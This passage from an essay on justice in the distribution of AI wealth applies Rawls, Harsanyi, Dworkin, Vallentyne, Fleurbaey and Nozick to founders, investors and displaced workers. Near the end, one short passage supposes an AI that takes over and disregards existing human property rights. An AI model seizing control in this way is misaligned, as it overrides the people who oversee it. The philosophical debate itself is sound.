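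Nobody has ever held such a meeting, but Rawls doesn't think this matters. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximises average happiness in their society, and that he would have agreed to that goal behind the veil, even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thinks the slaves should answer that people behind the veil would have rejected the slaveholder's principle. He thinks it would be wrong for them to answer that they never agreed to anything, because his own theory also relies on a hypothetical agreement. By the same reasoning, an AI founder can't escape a duty to share merely by pointing out that she never agreed to it.

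### The prospects of a social position

Rawls's difference principle compares social positions by what a representative person in each can expect over her whole life. If a society has k positions with expectations E₁ to Eₖ, the principle selects the arrangement that makes the smallest expectation as large as possible.

Rawls measures expectations in *primary goods*, the things citizens need whatever their plans. They include liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The prior principles already make liberties and opportunities equal, so in the simplest version only income and wealth vary. Rawls leaves it to people to make themselves happy with their share, so his numbers, unlike those in the case of Ada and Ben, do not measure well-being.

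Rawls's main example is a society in which people who start out as entrepreneurs have better prospects than people who start out as unskilled workers. The entrepreneurs' advantage is justified only if reducing it would leave the workers even worse off, for instance by slowing innovation. Rawls doesn't say whether this is true of any actual economy.

Rawls admits that any way of picking out the least advantaged is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests two. One counts everybody with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, and the other counts everybody with less than half the median. In *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 2001), a later restatement of the theory, he defines the least advantaged as the income class with the lowest expectations. The people in that class may differ from one arrangement to another.

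### Why Rawls does not judge single transactions

Rawls distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result. Sharing a cake illustrates *perfect procedural justice*. Equal slices are fair whatever method people use, and a good method is to let one person cut and choose last. A criminal trial illustrates *imperfect procedural justice*, because the right result is to convict only the guilty, but no trial procedure always achieves this. Gambling illustrates *pure procedural justice*, because it has no right result apart from the procedure. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each has at the end is fair. Rawls wants to treat shares of income and wealth this way, at least within a certain range.

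A fair procedure makes a distribution fair only if it is actually carried out. Otherwise almost any distribution would be fair, since almost any could have come about through fair bets. This is a good reply to Harsanyi's claim that a person born to lose had a chance in the "great lottery of life", because nobody held such a lottery.

The race between Ada and Ben resembles a fair bet, but on Rawls's view its result is fair only if they also entered it under just institutions. If Ada had a head start because her parents could pay for a better education, for example, even odds between two equally matched firms would show little about whether the system is fair.

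Rawls judges institutions instead of individual holdings for the practical reason that nobody could keep track of everyone's changing position and correct each change. He also thinks that people who meet the rules' conditions for a reward are entitled to it. But he thinks that many separate agreements, even if each is fair, can over time put great wealth in a few hands, and that this wealth can then undermine equal opportunity and political equality. Laws on inheritance, taxation and education have to prevent this. A user who subscribes to a chatbot, an engineer who accepts shares as pay and a fund that buys those shares may all deal fairly with one another while the ownership of AI becomes very concentrated. Rawls would leave their contracts alone and change the laws under which they make them.

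### Two readings of the difference principle

Suppose the better-off class in a society will have 100 each whatever happens. The worst-off class could have 40 each for certain, or half of its members, drawn at random, could have 90 each while the rest have nothing. The table also includes a third arrangement, in which a single coin toss determines whether everyone in the worst-off class does well or everyone does badly.

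| Arrangement | What the worst-off class gets | Expectation of the class | Expected holding of whoever is worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 40 each | 40 | 40 |
| Split | 90 for half, 0 for the other half | 45 | 0 |
| All or nothing | 90 for everyone or 0 for everyone | 45 | 45 |

The difference principle favours Split over Safe by 45 to 40 if it is about the expectations of a class, but Safe over Split by 40 to 0 if it is about the individuals who end up worst off. *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) calls these the ex ante and ex post versions. Both rank All or nothing above Safe. By contrast, *maximin*, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, picks the option whose worst possible result is best. It would pick Safe over All or nothing, which might leave everyone in the class with nothing. Economists often call the difference principle maximin too,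 but in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) Rawls insists that the two are very different.

Much of what Rawls writes supports the ex ante version. The principle refers to *expected* benefit. He describes an expectation as a person's life prospects seen from her social station, and the relevant stations as "starting places". Once institutions have made these starting places fair, he allows further inequalities to arise from people's free choices. He also won't consider complaints from people identified by name, and under Split those are the people with an obvious grievance.

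Rawls's reply to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates this last point. A country must choose one of three constitutions. The first gives Indians and British 100 each, the second gives Indians 120 and British 110, and the third gives Indians 115 and British 140. The difference principle selects the third, since its worst-off group has 115, compared with 110 and 100. The Indians might object that they would have had 120 under the second. Rawls answers that the principle applies to whoever is worst off, and does not guarantee that any particular group could not have done better under another constitution. On this view, someone who gets nothing under Split has no complaint just because *she* would have had 40 under Safe. She has a better complaint, that the worst off under Split, whoever they are, have less than the worst off under Safe.

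Reciprocity also favours the ex post version. Rawls holds that the better off should never gain to the detriment of the worse off, and he applies this to luck during life, such as illness, accidents and involuntary unemployment, as well as to talent and class. Institutions may use such luck only in ways that benefit everyone, including the least favoured. Split makes the lucky half better off than they would be under Safe and the unlucky half worse off.

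What Rawls calls the *strains of commitment* also count against the ex ante version. People behind the veil are making a permanent agreement, and Rawls thinks they can't make it in good faith unless they could keep to it even if the worst happened to them. He notes that this rules out some choices a person could rationally make. A gambler who loses can try to recover, but a party to this agreement has to go on accepting its principles. It is easier to imagine people doing this with 40 each than with nothing for life. A defender of the ex ante version could reply that the losers of a fair draw have less to resent than people whom society has sacrificed for others' benefit, which is the case Rawls mainly has in mind.

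Rawls's publicity requirement is less decisive. Citizens should be able to check, as far as possible, that their institutions satisfy the principles. If a class contains millions of people who face separate risks, its average income is a good guide to its expectation, so citizens can check either version. After a single transition to advanced AI, however, nobody can observe whether the losers had an even chance, only what they have now.

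The choice between the versions depends heavily on when the draw takes place. If it takes place at birth, half the class start life with an expectation of nothing. They then form their own income class, and Safe is better even on the ex ante version. If it takes place in middle age, the whole class starts life with an expectation of 45. But the losers' children will start near the bottom unless arrangements for inheritance and schooling prevent it. Rawls's principle can therefore allow a good deal of luck in careers and investments, as long as the results don't last. If the winners of the AI race keep their wealth for generations, the result of the race creates new starting places and should count in full on either version.

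Rawls would probably look first for a way to avoid the choice. If the winners under Split could share their gains without loss, everyone in the class would have 45, which would be better than Safe on both versions. If part of each transfer is lost, more than 80% must reach the loser for sharing to be better than Safe, because a winner can give up at most 50 without falling below 40, and the loser needs at least 40 of that.

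### The dispute with Harsanyi

Harsanyi had used a veil of ignorance before Rawls, and he drew a different conclusion from it. His chooser assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone. If the n members of a society have utilities u₁ to uₙ, her expected utility is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

which is the average utility of the society. If she maximises her expected utility, she will therefore want institutions that make the average as high as possible. (This argument is separate from his 1955 theorem, which needs no veil.)

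*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) objects that Rawls makes people behind the veil follow maximin, which leads to absurd decisions. Its best-known example is a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago. She has to fly to take the better job, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she considers only the worst possible result of each choice, so she must stay in New York.

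Rawls agrees that maximin is a bad rule for most choices and gives a similar example. One option pays either nothing or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second. When n is 1,000, this means giving up a chance of 1,000 to make sure of 0.001. He thinks the rule makes sense only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, she cares little about getting more than the minimum she can secure, and the other options could lead to results she could not accept. He argues that a choice of basic principles comes close to meeting all three conditions, especially when liberty is at stake. A person who cares deeply about her religion would not risk being in a persecuted minority for the chance of extra privileges in a majority.

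He also has two objections to Harsanyi's equal probabilities. The first is that not knowing the odds is no evidence that they are even, and people who must justify their choice to their descendants should not rely on a guess. This seems only half right, because someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst were sure to happen, and the evidence doesn't support that either. The second is that Harsanyi's average combines numbers from different people with different aims. A chooser who averages them has to value a monk's life as the monk does and a banker's as the banker does, as if she had no aims of her own. Rawls thinks the average is therefore not really anyone's expectation.

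The practical difference between the two theories depends on how much the chooser dislikes risk. Suppose that in one society 90% of people have an income of 80 and the rest have 30, while in another everyone has 35. The difference principle selects the second. Harsanyi's chooser would select the first unless she were extremely cautious. If utility is −1/xᵏ, where x is income and a larger k means more caution, she prefers the second society only when k is above about 15. Someone that cautious would rather have a guaranteed income of 105 than an even chance of 100 or 200.

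In the earlier book, Rawls suggests that reasonable people facing such an important choice might be cautious enough to bring the two theories close together. In the later one, he denies that his case for the difference principle rests on any special dislike of uncertainty, which he says would be a very weak argument. He now compares the difference principle with a rule that maximises average utility but guarantees everyone the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a decent minimum income. Since this rule already prevents the worst results, maximin gives no strong reason to reject it.

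His case against it starts from equal shares. Free and equal citizens would accept a departure from equality if everybody gained. They could keep accepting larger inequalities, but they should stop when the next gain for the better off would be a loss for the worse off. Talented people have already benefited from talents they did nothing to deserve, so they can accept these terms without being ill-treated. This is a moral argument about reciprocity, and it would be nearly as strong without the veil. Rawls concedes that it is less evident than his case for equal liberties. Harsanyi seems to be right about maximin as a decision rule, but the difference principle doesn't depend on it.

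Harsanyi also objects that Rawls would neglect the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate in wealth, health or talent. He imagines a doctor who has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Giving priority to the worse off seems to mean treating the second patient. Rawls's principle doesn't apply here, because it is a rule for institutions and Rawls assumes everyone's health is within the normal range. This answers the example, but it means the principle offers little help with some of the most important decisions a society has to make.

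Gustafsson, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people would reject the principle even if they had no idea how likely they were to be any particular person. He thinks that in some cases they could tell it was in nobody's interest. The ex post version is open to this kind of objection. In the earlier example, a million people could have 50 each, or 51 each except for one person, chosen at random, who gets nothing. The ex post version rejects the second option because it leaves one person with nothing, even though it gives everybody a better prospect. The ex ante version accepts that option, but it also accepts Split, which leaves half a class with nothing.

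Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. Fleurbaey's milder criteria, which give the worst off extra weight but not all the weight, suggest another response. A judge who adopts one of them can accept a one-in-a-million risk and still reject Split, but gives up the difference principle.

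### Whether a founder's fortune passes

Applying the principle to AI wealth first requires identifying the least advantaged. Losing a job to AI does not necessarily put someone in that group, since a former lawyer with savings and a paid-off house may be far better off than a cleaner who still has a job. Unskilled workers may also not remain the worst-off class if AI replaces office work sooner than manual work. Rawls's test of less than half the median income would adapt to such changes better than a test tied to one occupation.

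Under the difference principle, a large fortune is just only if reducing it would harm the worst-off class. Suppose a government can vary the tax on AI founders, with the following invented results.

| Founder's fortune ($ billion) | Expectation of the worst-off class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 50 | 40 |
| 200 | 37 |

If the founder keeps $10 billion, her fortune helps the worst off, but a larger one would help them more. Rawls calls such a scheme just throughout, though not the best. The scheme is perfectly just if she keeps $50 billion and unjust if she keeps $200 billion. At $200 billion, the worst off have 37, but they would have 40 if she kept only $50 billion, so the other $150 billion harms them. The founder could still truthfully say that they have gained from her success, since they would otherwise have 30.

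The size of a fortune isn't enough to show whether it passes the test. That also depends on how founders and investors would have behaved under other tax rules, and what the government would have done with the revenue. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that a 50% tax above $10 billion would have put off Bill Gates, which suggests that the largest fortunes exceed what is needed as an incentive. But a founder decides whether to start a company before she knows if it will succeed, so the reward for success may have to be large to make up for the small chance of it. If one founder in a thousand makes $50 billion and the others make nothing, the average is $50 million, which is a less extravagant reward for years of risky work.

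Even so, a fortune that passes this test may fail an earlier one. Rawls thinks that everyone's political liberties should have their *fair value*, meaning that rich and poor citizens should have a roughly equal chance to influence politics. This requirement belongs to the first principle, so no benefit to the poor can make up for violating it. If $50 billion enables a founder to dominate public debate or shape the laws that govern her own company, raising the income of the worst off doesn't justify it. This judgment depends on the size of the fortune she ends up with, however long her odds were at the start.

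Rawls didn't expect the difference principle to permit enormous fortunes. He anticipates the objection that it could allow the rich to gain a billion dollars if this raised the prospects of the poor by a penny, and forbid the same gain if it cost the poor a penny. He replies that such cases would not arise in a just society, because well-educated people would compete for the best-paid work and bring its rewards down. Nor is he concerned about the high earnings of opera singers, which reflect strong demand for a rare ability, because there are so few of them. AI founders are also few but, unlike most opera singers, they can control technology that whole industries depend on.

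If only a handful of firms can afford to build the most capable AI, competition among talented people may not bring those firms' profits down. Rawls discusses a similar failure among doctors, and writes that society should try to restore competition and might have to reconsider the difference principle if it could not. Advanced AI could also undermine reciprocity. Rawls assumes that the more and less advantaged produce things together and need each other's willing cooperation. If AI did nearly all the work, its owners might no longer need anyone else's cooperation, and the argument for the difference principle would have to rest on equal citizenship alone.

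### Ownership before redistribution

Many readers took Rawls to be defending a capitalist welfare state. According to a review of the book *Property-Owning Democracy*, he later called this a misunderstanding and accepted part of the blame. He had in mind a *property-owning democracy*, a term he took from the economist James Meade. It spreads capital and skills widely at the beginning of each period, through education and inheritance laws, whereas a welfare state lets a small class own most of the capital and gives income to those who need help at the end of each period. Rawls thought that liberal socialism might also satisfy his principles, depending on a country's history and traditions.

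Suppose Ada owns an AI company outright and the government taxes her each year so that she and Ben both have 50. Alternatively, suppose each owns half and receives 50 a year from it. Either way, their incomes are equal in every state of the world, so they are equal both ex ante and ex post if only income counts. But in the first case Ada decides what the company does and Ben depends on a government she may be able to influence, while in the second they have equal control. This difference matters to Rawls because he wants citizens to manage their own affairs and deal with one another as equals, and he counts authority and the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods. If the shares being compared include these goods, Ben has less than Ada in the first case, both ex ante and ex post.

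The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, also by Huang and Manning, applies this ideal to AI. It argues that owners who no longer need a large workforce will have less reason to compromise with workers, so people without a stake in the AI economy may be unable to defend their interests. This argument strengthens Rawls's case for spreading ownership but weakens his case for relying on education, because skills are worth less if AI can supply them cheaply.

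Giving everyone capital once would not be enough, because many people might soon sell it, as Russians did with their vouchers. Rawls calls for ownership to be dispersed steadily over time, which in practice means taxing large estates repeatedly and giving each generation new endowments. A property-owning democracy therefore also redistributes, but it redistributes more capital and less income than a welfare state does, and it acts earlier.

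### The limits of one country

Rawls designed the difference principle for a single society. In *The Law of Peoples*, he rejected a worldwide version and proposed a duty to assist societies that lack the means to establish just or decent institutions. Once they have such institutions, the duty ends, even if large gaps in wealth remain. He imagines two countries that start equally rich. One chooses to industrialise, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. He thinks it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second, since each is responsible for its own choice.

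The philosophers Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge think Rawls's own reasoning should have led him to apply his principles globally. Beitz argues that trade and investment have made the world a single scheme of cooperation, so a principle for sharing the benefits of cooperation should apply worldwide. Pogge points out that people don't choose the country they are born in, any more than their class or talents. If people behind the veil didn't know their nationality, they would care about the worst-off position in the world.

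Under Rawls's view, the United States could satisfy the difference principle by using AI wealth to raise the prospects of its own poorest class. It would owe other countries, including those with no AI companies, nothing beyond the help they need to sustain decent institutions. Under a worldwide difference principle, most of the least advantaged would live outside the countries where the profits arise, and a founder's fortune would have to be justified to them. Rawls's example of two countries fits AI poorly. Few countries lack a leading AI company because their citizens preferred leisure, and many never had the capital, chips or trained engineers to compete. But Rawls could still say that a shared world market is not a shared political society, and that no world government exists to apply the principle and answer to the people it affects.

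## Luck, choice and entitlement to AI wealth

Rawls's difference principle doesn't depend on how people came to be badly off. Someone who gambled away a fortune and someone who never had one may belong to the same worst-off class and have the same claim. *Luck egalitarians* disagree, because they think justice requires compensating people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Libertarians think a person may keep whatever she acquired honestly, however lucky she was. Owners of AI wealth can appeal to both views by saying that they took risks other people declined and that their customers paid willingly.

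### Dworkin's island

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the distinction between option luck and brute luck that luck egalitarians rely on. He defined *option luck* as "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out" (quoted in Vallentyne, 2002, *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*). It covers risks that a person should have anticipated and could have declined. *Brute luck* is how all other risks turn out. A shareholder whose shares rise has good option luck, while someone hurt by a falling meteorite has bad brute luck.

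Dworkin would not make society compensate people for bad option luck, provided they started as equals. He illustrates an equal start with shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island, who each get the same number of clamshells to bid for land and other resources. The auction ends when nobody prefers someone else's purchases to her own, a condition he calls the *envy test*. If one islander then plants a risky crop and gets rich while another plants a safe one, the second has no claim on the first, because she could have taken the same gamble.

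The auction can't deal with differences in health and talent, since an islander who can't work will soon envy those who can. Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people would have bought if they had equal money and did not know whether they had a disability. Under the scheme described in course notes from Pomona College (2023), the government works out the average insurance policy people would have bought, collects the premium from everyone as a tax, and pays the benefit to everyone with the disability. If people would have bought $30,000 a year of cover against a 10% risk, the premium at fair odds is $3,000, so everyone pays $3,000 a year in tax and a tenth of them receive $30,000.

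Pomona College's *Dworkin and the Social Safety Net* (2023) applies the same method to underemployment. Dworkin doesn't think people would insure themselves up to the highest incomes. The premium would be so large that anyone who turned out to have a very valuable talent would have to spend her life using it to pay the premium. This problem is known as the slavery of the talented. His scheme therefore guarantees an income well below what the most successful people earn.

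This reason for a modest guarantee doesn't apply to the owners of AI companies, because they can pay their premium by handing over shares, while a surgeon has to operate to pay hers. People who could have insured against ending up without AI shares might have chosen something close to equality, as Ada and Ben did when they agreed to take $50 million each. The main reason to stop short of full equality would be to preserve founders' incentives.

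Some people object that a policy nobody bought can't turn bad brute luck into bad option luck. Others worry that the average policy would pay too little to meet a disabled person's needs. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, explains that this can happen even if the insurance market works perfectly, because people buying insurance want money in the situations where it will do them the most good, which are not always the ones where they would be worst off.

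Suppose someone will have $50,000 whatever happens, but has an even chance of an injury that halves the benefit she gets from any sum of money. With square-root utility, her best plan is to have $80,000 if she stays healthy and $20,000 if she is injured. To be equally well off either way, she would need the reverse. Fleurbaey concludes that insurance markets deal well with the loss of replaceable property but badly with damage to health or productive talent. They would therefore suit a founder who might lose the value of her shares better than a worker who might lose the use of her skill.

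### A founder, an investor and two people without shares

The founder of a successful AI company chose to start it and keep her shares, though she could have partly insured herself by selling some early. Her talents, her education, and the country and decade in which she could raise the money were not her choice. Dworkin's defence of option luck requires an equal start, so he could not treat her whole fortune as the result of a fair gamble. Her fortune isn't all brute luck either, since other people with the same advantages declined the risk.

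A fortune may also be partly brute luck if its owner made the choice that led to it but could not have foreseen its size. Vallentyne imagines two people who each choose between two options, either of which they reasonably expect to be worth 60. One gets 100 and the other gets nothing. They chose freely, but neither could have foreseen the result, so he suggests that luck egalitarians should treat the difference between each result and 60 as brute luck. The lucky one would then give the other 50. Similarly, an engineer might have joined an AI start-up with no reason to think her shares could ever be worth more than $1 million. If they are now worth $44 million, $43 million of that looks like brute luck, even though she chose the job.

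An early investor comes closer to Dworkin's idea of a gambler. She picked the company, knew that she might lose everything, and could have spread her money more widely. But if the company was private, most people could not invest in it, and someone who saw the same opportunity but couldn't buy in did not decline the gamble. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts private firms' share of American corporate capital at 19%, up from 8% in 2000.

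A worker whose skill loses its value, such as a translator or an illustrator, chose her training. She could hardly have foreseen what AI would do if she trained in 1995, and even if she trained in 2024, when she had some warning, her loss isn't necessarily option luck. Vallentyne describes two travellers in a storm who can stop or go on, with the same chance of being struck by lightning either way. They know the risk, but their choice doesn't affect it, so the result is brute luck. The worker's loss is also brute luck if AI threatened every career open to her about equally.

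Someone who loses out to AI could not have insured against it, for the reasons Korinek and Stiglitz give, so on Dworkin's view she has a claim to the benefit that people would have bought in a fair market. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, criticises the strict conditions Dworkin attaches to such payments. Dworkin wants to spare talented people from having to work full-time at one type of job, and Brown argues that less talented workers deserve the same concern.

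The person too poor to buy shares made no relevant choice, unless she is poor because of earlier gambles. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stock in 2022. If she manages to invest $100 and her shares rise tenfold, she gains $900, while someone who makes the same decision with $1 million gains $9 million. She can't afford insurance either. Of the four, she has the clearest claim under Dworkin's theory, because it requires people to have equal resources before they start to gamble.

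### Equal opportunities and unequal lives

Luck egalitarians also disagree about when to measure luck. In the ex post version, which Vallentyne calls brute luck egalitarianism, people receive compensation for how brute luck actually turns out. He defends an ex ante version, *equality of initial opportunities*, which treats each life as a decision tree that branches at each choice and chance event. It requires everyone's tree to be equally valuable at the start, and as valuable as possible. People have a claim to compensation for later bad luck only if a policy of paying it makes the trees more valuable.

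In Vallentyne's main example, everyone has a 90% chance of getting 100 and a 10% chance of getting nothing, whatever they choose. The only alternative is a compensation scheme so expensive to run that everyone would get 10. Vallentyne argues that the ex post version requires the scheme, even though it would cut everyone's expectation from 90 to 10. If compensation cost nothing and people were even slightly averse to risk, the two versions would lead to the same result.

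The example counts against people who care only about equality, but not against ex post judges in general. Fleurbaey's judge, who also cares how much people have, would refuse the scheme too. If she weighs amounts by their square roots, she considers the lottery's outcome as good as everyone having 81.

Vallentyne's valuation of a person's opportunities also depends on how likely she is to choose well. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of getting 100 without doing anything, and an 80% chance of having to choose between an option worth 200 and one worth nothing. If she has a 90% chance of choosing well, her opportunities are worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 200 = 164. If she has an 80% chance, they are worth 148. People who know little about stock markets may be more likely to sell shares too early, as many Russians did with their vouchers. If so, giving everyone the same shares in AI companies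 would not give them equal opportunities.

The philosopher Brian Barry objected that a caste system would still be unjust if a fair lottery at birth assigned people to castes. Vallentyne admits that Barry's view matches common sense. He replies that castes would rarely give people the best opportunities because they waste talent and cause resentment, and that risk-averse people would value a place in such a lottery less. But he accepts that a caste system with equal basic rights could in principle be just. By the same reasoning, a raffle at birth for ownership of all AI companies could be just if sharing them were costly enough.

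In another objection, people in one group have a 99% chance of a wonderful life, and people in a second group have a 1% chance. Because their opportunities are so unequal, everyone in the first group seems to owe compensation to everyone in the second. Even the unlucky few in the first group would owe compensation to the lucky few in the second. For example, someone born rich whose AI company failed might owe money to someone born poor whose AI company succeeded. Vallentyne finds this troubling, but notes that the lucky members of the first group could usually pay all the compensation. He adds that the ex post version has similar results when people win or lose everything through option luck.

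In some cases, the two versions hardly differ. If doctors discover that a child has always had a genetic disposition to a disease, Vallentyne thinks the child is owed compensation, because her opportunities were never equal, whatever people believed. The same may be true of the race between Ada and Ben. If Ada's technical approach was bound to succeed and Ben's was bound to fail, they never had equal opportunities, although everybody thought their chances were equal.

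### When a fair gamble goes badly

Fleurbaey rejects the idea that people are responsible for their option luck. He describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind, has an accident just then, and needs a very expensive operation. The motorcyclist chose to ride without a helmet, but he had no control over whether he would crash at that moment. Leaving him to die because he can't pay seems out of proportion to his mistake.

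Dworkin argues that people who like a risky life should be free to live one, and that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers. Fleurbaey replies that even people with a taste for risk rarely want to lose. He illustrates his objection with a society where 40% of people inherit $100,000 and the rest inherit nothing. The government first equalises inheritances at $40,000 each. Half the population keeps the money and the other half invests it. Three quarters of the investors double their money, while the rest lose everything.

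| Policy | Savers (half the population) | Lucky investors (three eighths) | Unlucky investors (one eighth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further transfers | $40,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Investors pool their results | $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Everyone had an equal start and a safe alternative, yet without further transfers an eighth of the population ends up destitute. Fleurbaey shows that this policy can have a rationale if society judges each person by how well off she would have been if she had been cautious. By that standard nobody needs help, because everybody could have kept $40,000. Under the second policy, people who made the same choice get the same result. Investors gain on average from investing, and nobody bears her personal bad luck.

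Pooling would be hard to apply to AI companies. If every founder received the average of $50 million from the earlier example, many people would start companies just to collect the money. A guaranteed minimum for the losers would prevent destitution at a much lower cost.

Keith Hyams's *On the contribution of ex ante equality to ex post fairness* (2017) is about how far equal chances can make an unequal result fair. For a luck egalitarian, much depends on whether people could have refused the gamble. If Ada and Ben had to take part in Fair Lottery, the result was brute luck, although neither had an advantage. If they chose the lottery when they could have had Equal Split, it was option luck. The prospects and outcomes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from these alone which kind of luck was involved.

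The philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that inequalities from option luck, the luck of voluntary gambles, are just without qualification, though he allowed that the losers' choices may make them legitimate. Williams (2013) replies in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice* that choice can sometimes make the inequality itself just.

Vallentyne thinks a government may tax lottery winners to help people who lost all their money on tickets, provided it announces the tax beforehand. The tax is then part of the gamble that people accept when they buy a ticket. He sees no reason to treat the untaxed prizes as the natural ones. A government could similarly now announce a tax on future AI fortunes, and founders could take it into account when they decide how much to risk.

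### Nozick and the history of a fortune

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that people are entitled to what they have if they came to have it in the right way, whatever the overall distribution looks like. His theory has three principles. The principle of *acquisition* covers how people come to own things that nobody owned before, which is legitimate only if it doesn't leave others worse off. The principle of *transfer* covers gifts and voluntary exchanges. The principle of *rectification* covers what people must do if someone has broken either of the other two.

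Robert Nozick's best-known argument asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think is fair, such as an equal one. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket. A million people come to see him in a season, and he ends up with $250,000. The distribution is no longer equal, but everyone who paid him was entitled to their money and chose to spend it that way. To keep shares equal, the government would have to continually prevent such payments or take the money back.

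In an AI version of Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example, everyone starts with the same amount of money, and 100 million people willingly pay a company $20 a month for a chatbot. The company takes in $24 billion a year. On Nozick's view, the size of its owners' fortune does not make it unjust. He would also side with the winner who says she never sold anyone insurance, because people owe nothing under a contract they would have signed but didn't.

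Under Nozick's theory, we therefore can't rank the four arrangements in the running example by expected or actual shares. Fixed Winner would be just if Ada had honestly bought both firms, and Equal Split would be unjust if a government had imposed it on her. Someone who holds this view may still hope that people will choose to share.

One weakness of the argument is that voluntary exchanges affect people who took no part in them. Cohen objected that the fans' children may grow up in a much less equal society than their parents started with. In the AI version, an illustrator who has never used a chatbot may lose her job because other people use them. Nozick could answer that she never had a right to her customers. A second weakness is that the starting shares may not have exempted people from all later taxes. If people received their equal shares on the understanding that the government would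 tax very large fortunes, the tax takes nothing that Chamberlain was promised.

### What AI companies took from others

Nozick's theory can also support a claim against AI companies, since they built their models with public research and other people's writing. Researchers who published their methods let everyone use them, and a company that uses them leaves them available to others, so on Nozick's view it probably owes those researchers nothing. Taxpayers who funded the research have a different complaint, because Nozick thought that taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour. But that complaint is against the government, and it doesn't obviously entitle them to a share in a company that later used the results.

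Under Nozick's theory, writers' claims depend on what they own. If they sold permission to use their books, the transfer was voluntary. If a company copied books it had no right to copy, it owes the writers rectification, however useful the model is. If copyright is only a legal privilege and not a natural right, it is unclear whether the theory implies that training on a book wrongs its author.

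It is also unclear how much a company would owe. Suppose a million writers contributed equally to the text it used to train a model. The model would be practically as good without any one writer's work, so the company would have paid almost nothing for that writer's permission, and compensation based on separate bargains would be tiny. Compensation based on a joint bargain could be very large, because the company could not have built the model if all the writers had refused. In either case, the money would go to the writers whose rights the company had violated, not to everyone alive.

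Nozick recognised that people often can't trace old injustices. He tentatively suggested, as a rough rule for such cases, arranging society so that whichever group ends up worst off does as well as possible. This rule is close to Rawls's difference principle. So a libertarian who believes that much of today's wealth has an unjust history may have to accept a good deal of redistribution, at least for a time.

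### Wealth held before advanced AI

How people got their wealth matters more if the resulting distribution will last. Trammell and Patel argue that once AI and robots can do all work, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Until now, new machines have raised wages because people were needed to use them, and extra machines were of little use without more workers. If robots can work without people, capital can keep accumulating without raising anyone's wages.

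Ownership is already very unequal. The *Gini coefficient* is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stock. Differences in saving could widen the gap. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one saves all its income while the other spends half, the first will be about ten times as rich as the second after 50 years. That difference is brute luck for the children, even though their parents chose how much to save.

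Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates this argument's claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero from its claim that a global progressive tax on capital will then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Someone could accept the first claim and still look for other remedies. Trammell and Patel themselves discuss helping small investors pool their money and requiring the rich to spend more.

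In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (early 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that people's present wealth will permanently determine their place in society. One is that voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs today may be less generous to unemployed plutocrats who never die. He also describes an inequality between generations. If everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in one year, someone who saves half will have $25 million at the start of the next. A neighbour who spent everything had the same chance to invest, but a person born a century later, after growth has slowed, did not.

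*AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, prompted a similar dispute about outer space. In its epilogue, people can trade claims to distant resources for assets on Earth, so people who are already rich can end up owning much of space. A government could prevent this by making the claims impossible to sell, or by leaving most of the resources unallocated so that later generations can claim them. Nozick's condition on acquisition is also relevant, because nobody owns these resources yet, and whoever claims a galaxy first may leave less for people who come later.

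AI systems might also not uphold human property rights. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over. A commenter replied that companies are more likely to build AI that follows their instructions, in which case property rights could survive.

According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Wei Dai objected that Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal to govern advanced AI through companies whose shares people around the world could buy may let founders and early investors keep a reward for having put everyone else in danger. Bostrom replied that governments don't currently tax people for increasing the risk of human extinction, and that it might be wrong to punish them financially afterwards for following existing incentives. He suggested moral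 praise and blame instead. He would accept higher taxes, though not rates close to 100%.

His reply is stronger for past gains than for future ones. Vallentyne also thinks retroactive taxes on people's choices are problematic, but neither argument rules out a high tax that a government announces before the gains arrive. The appeal to option luck is also weaker if a founder stakes other people's lives as well as her own money, because those people didn't accept the gamble and whatever happens to them will be brute luck.

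### Answering someone without shares

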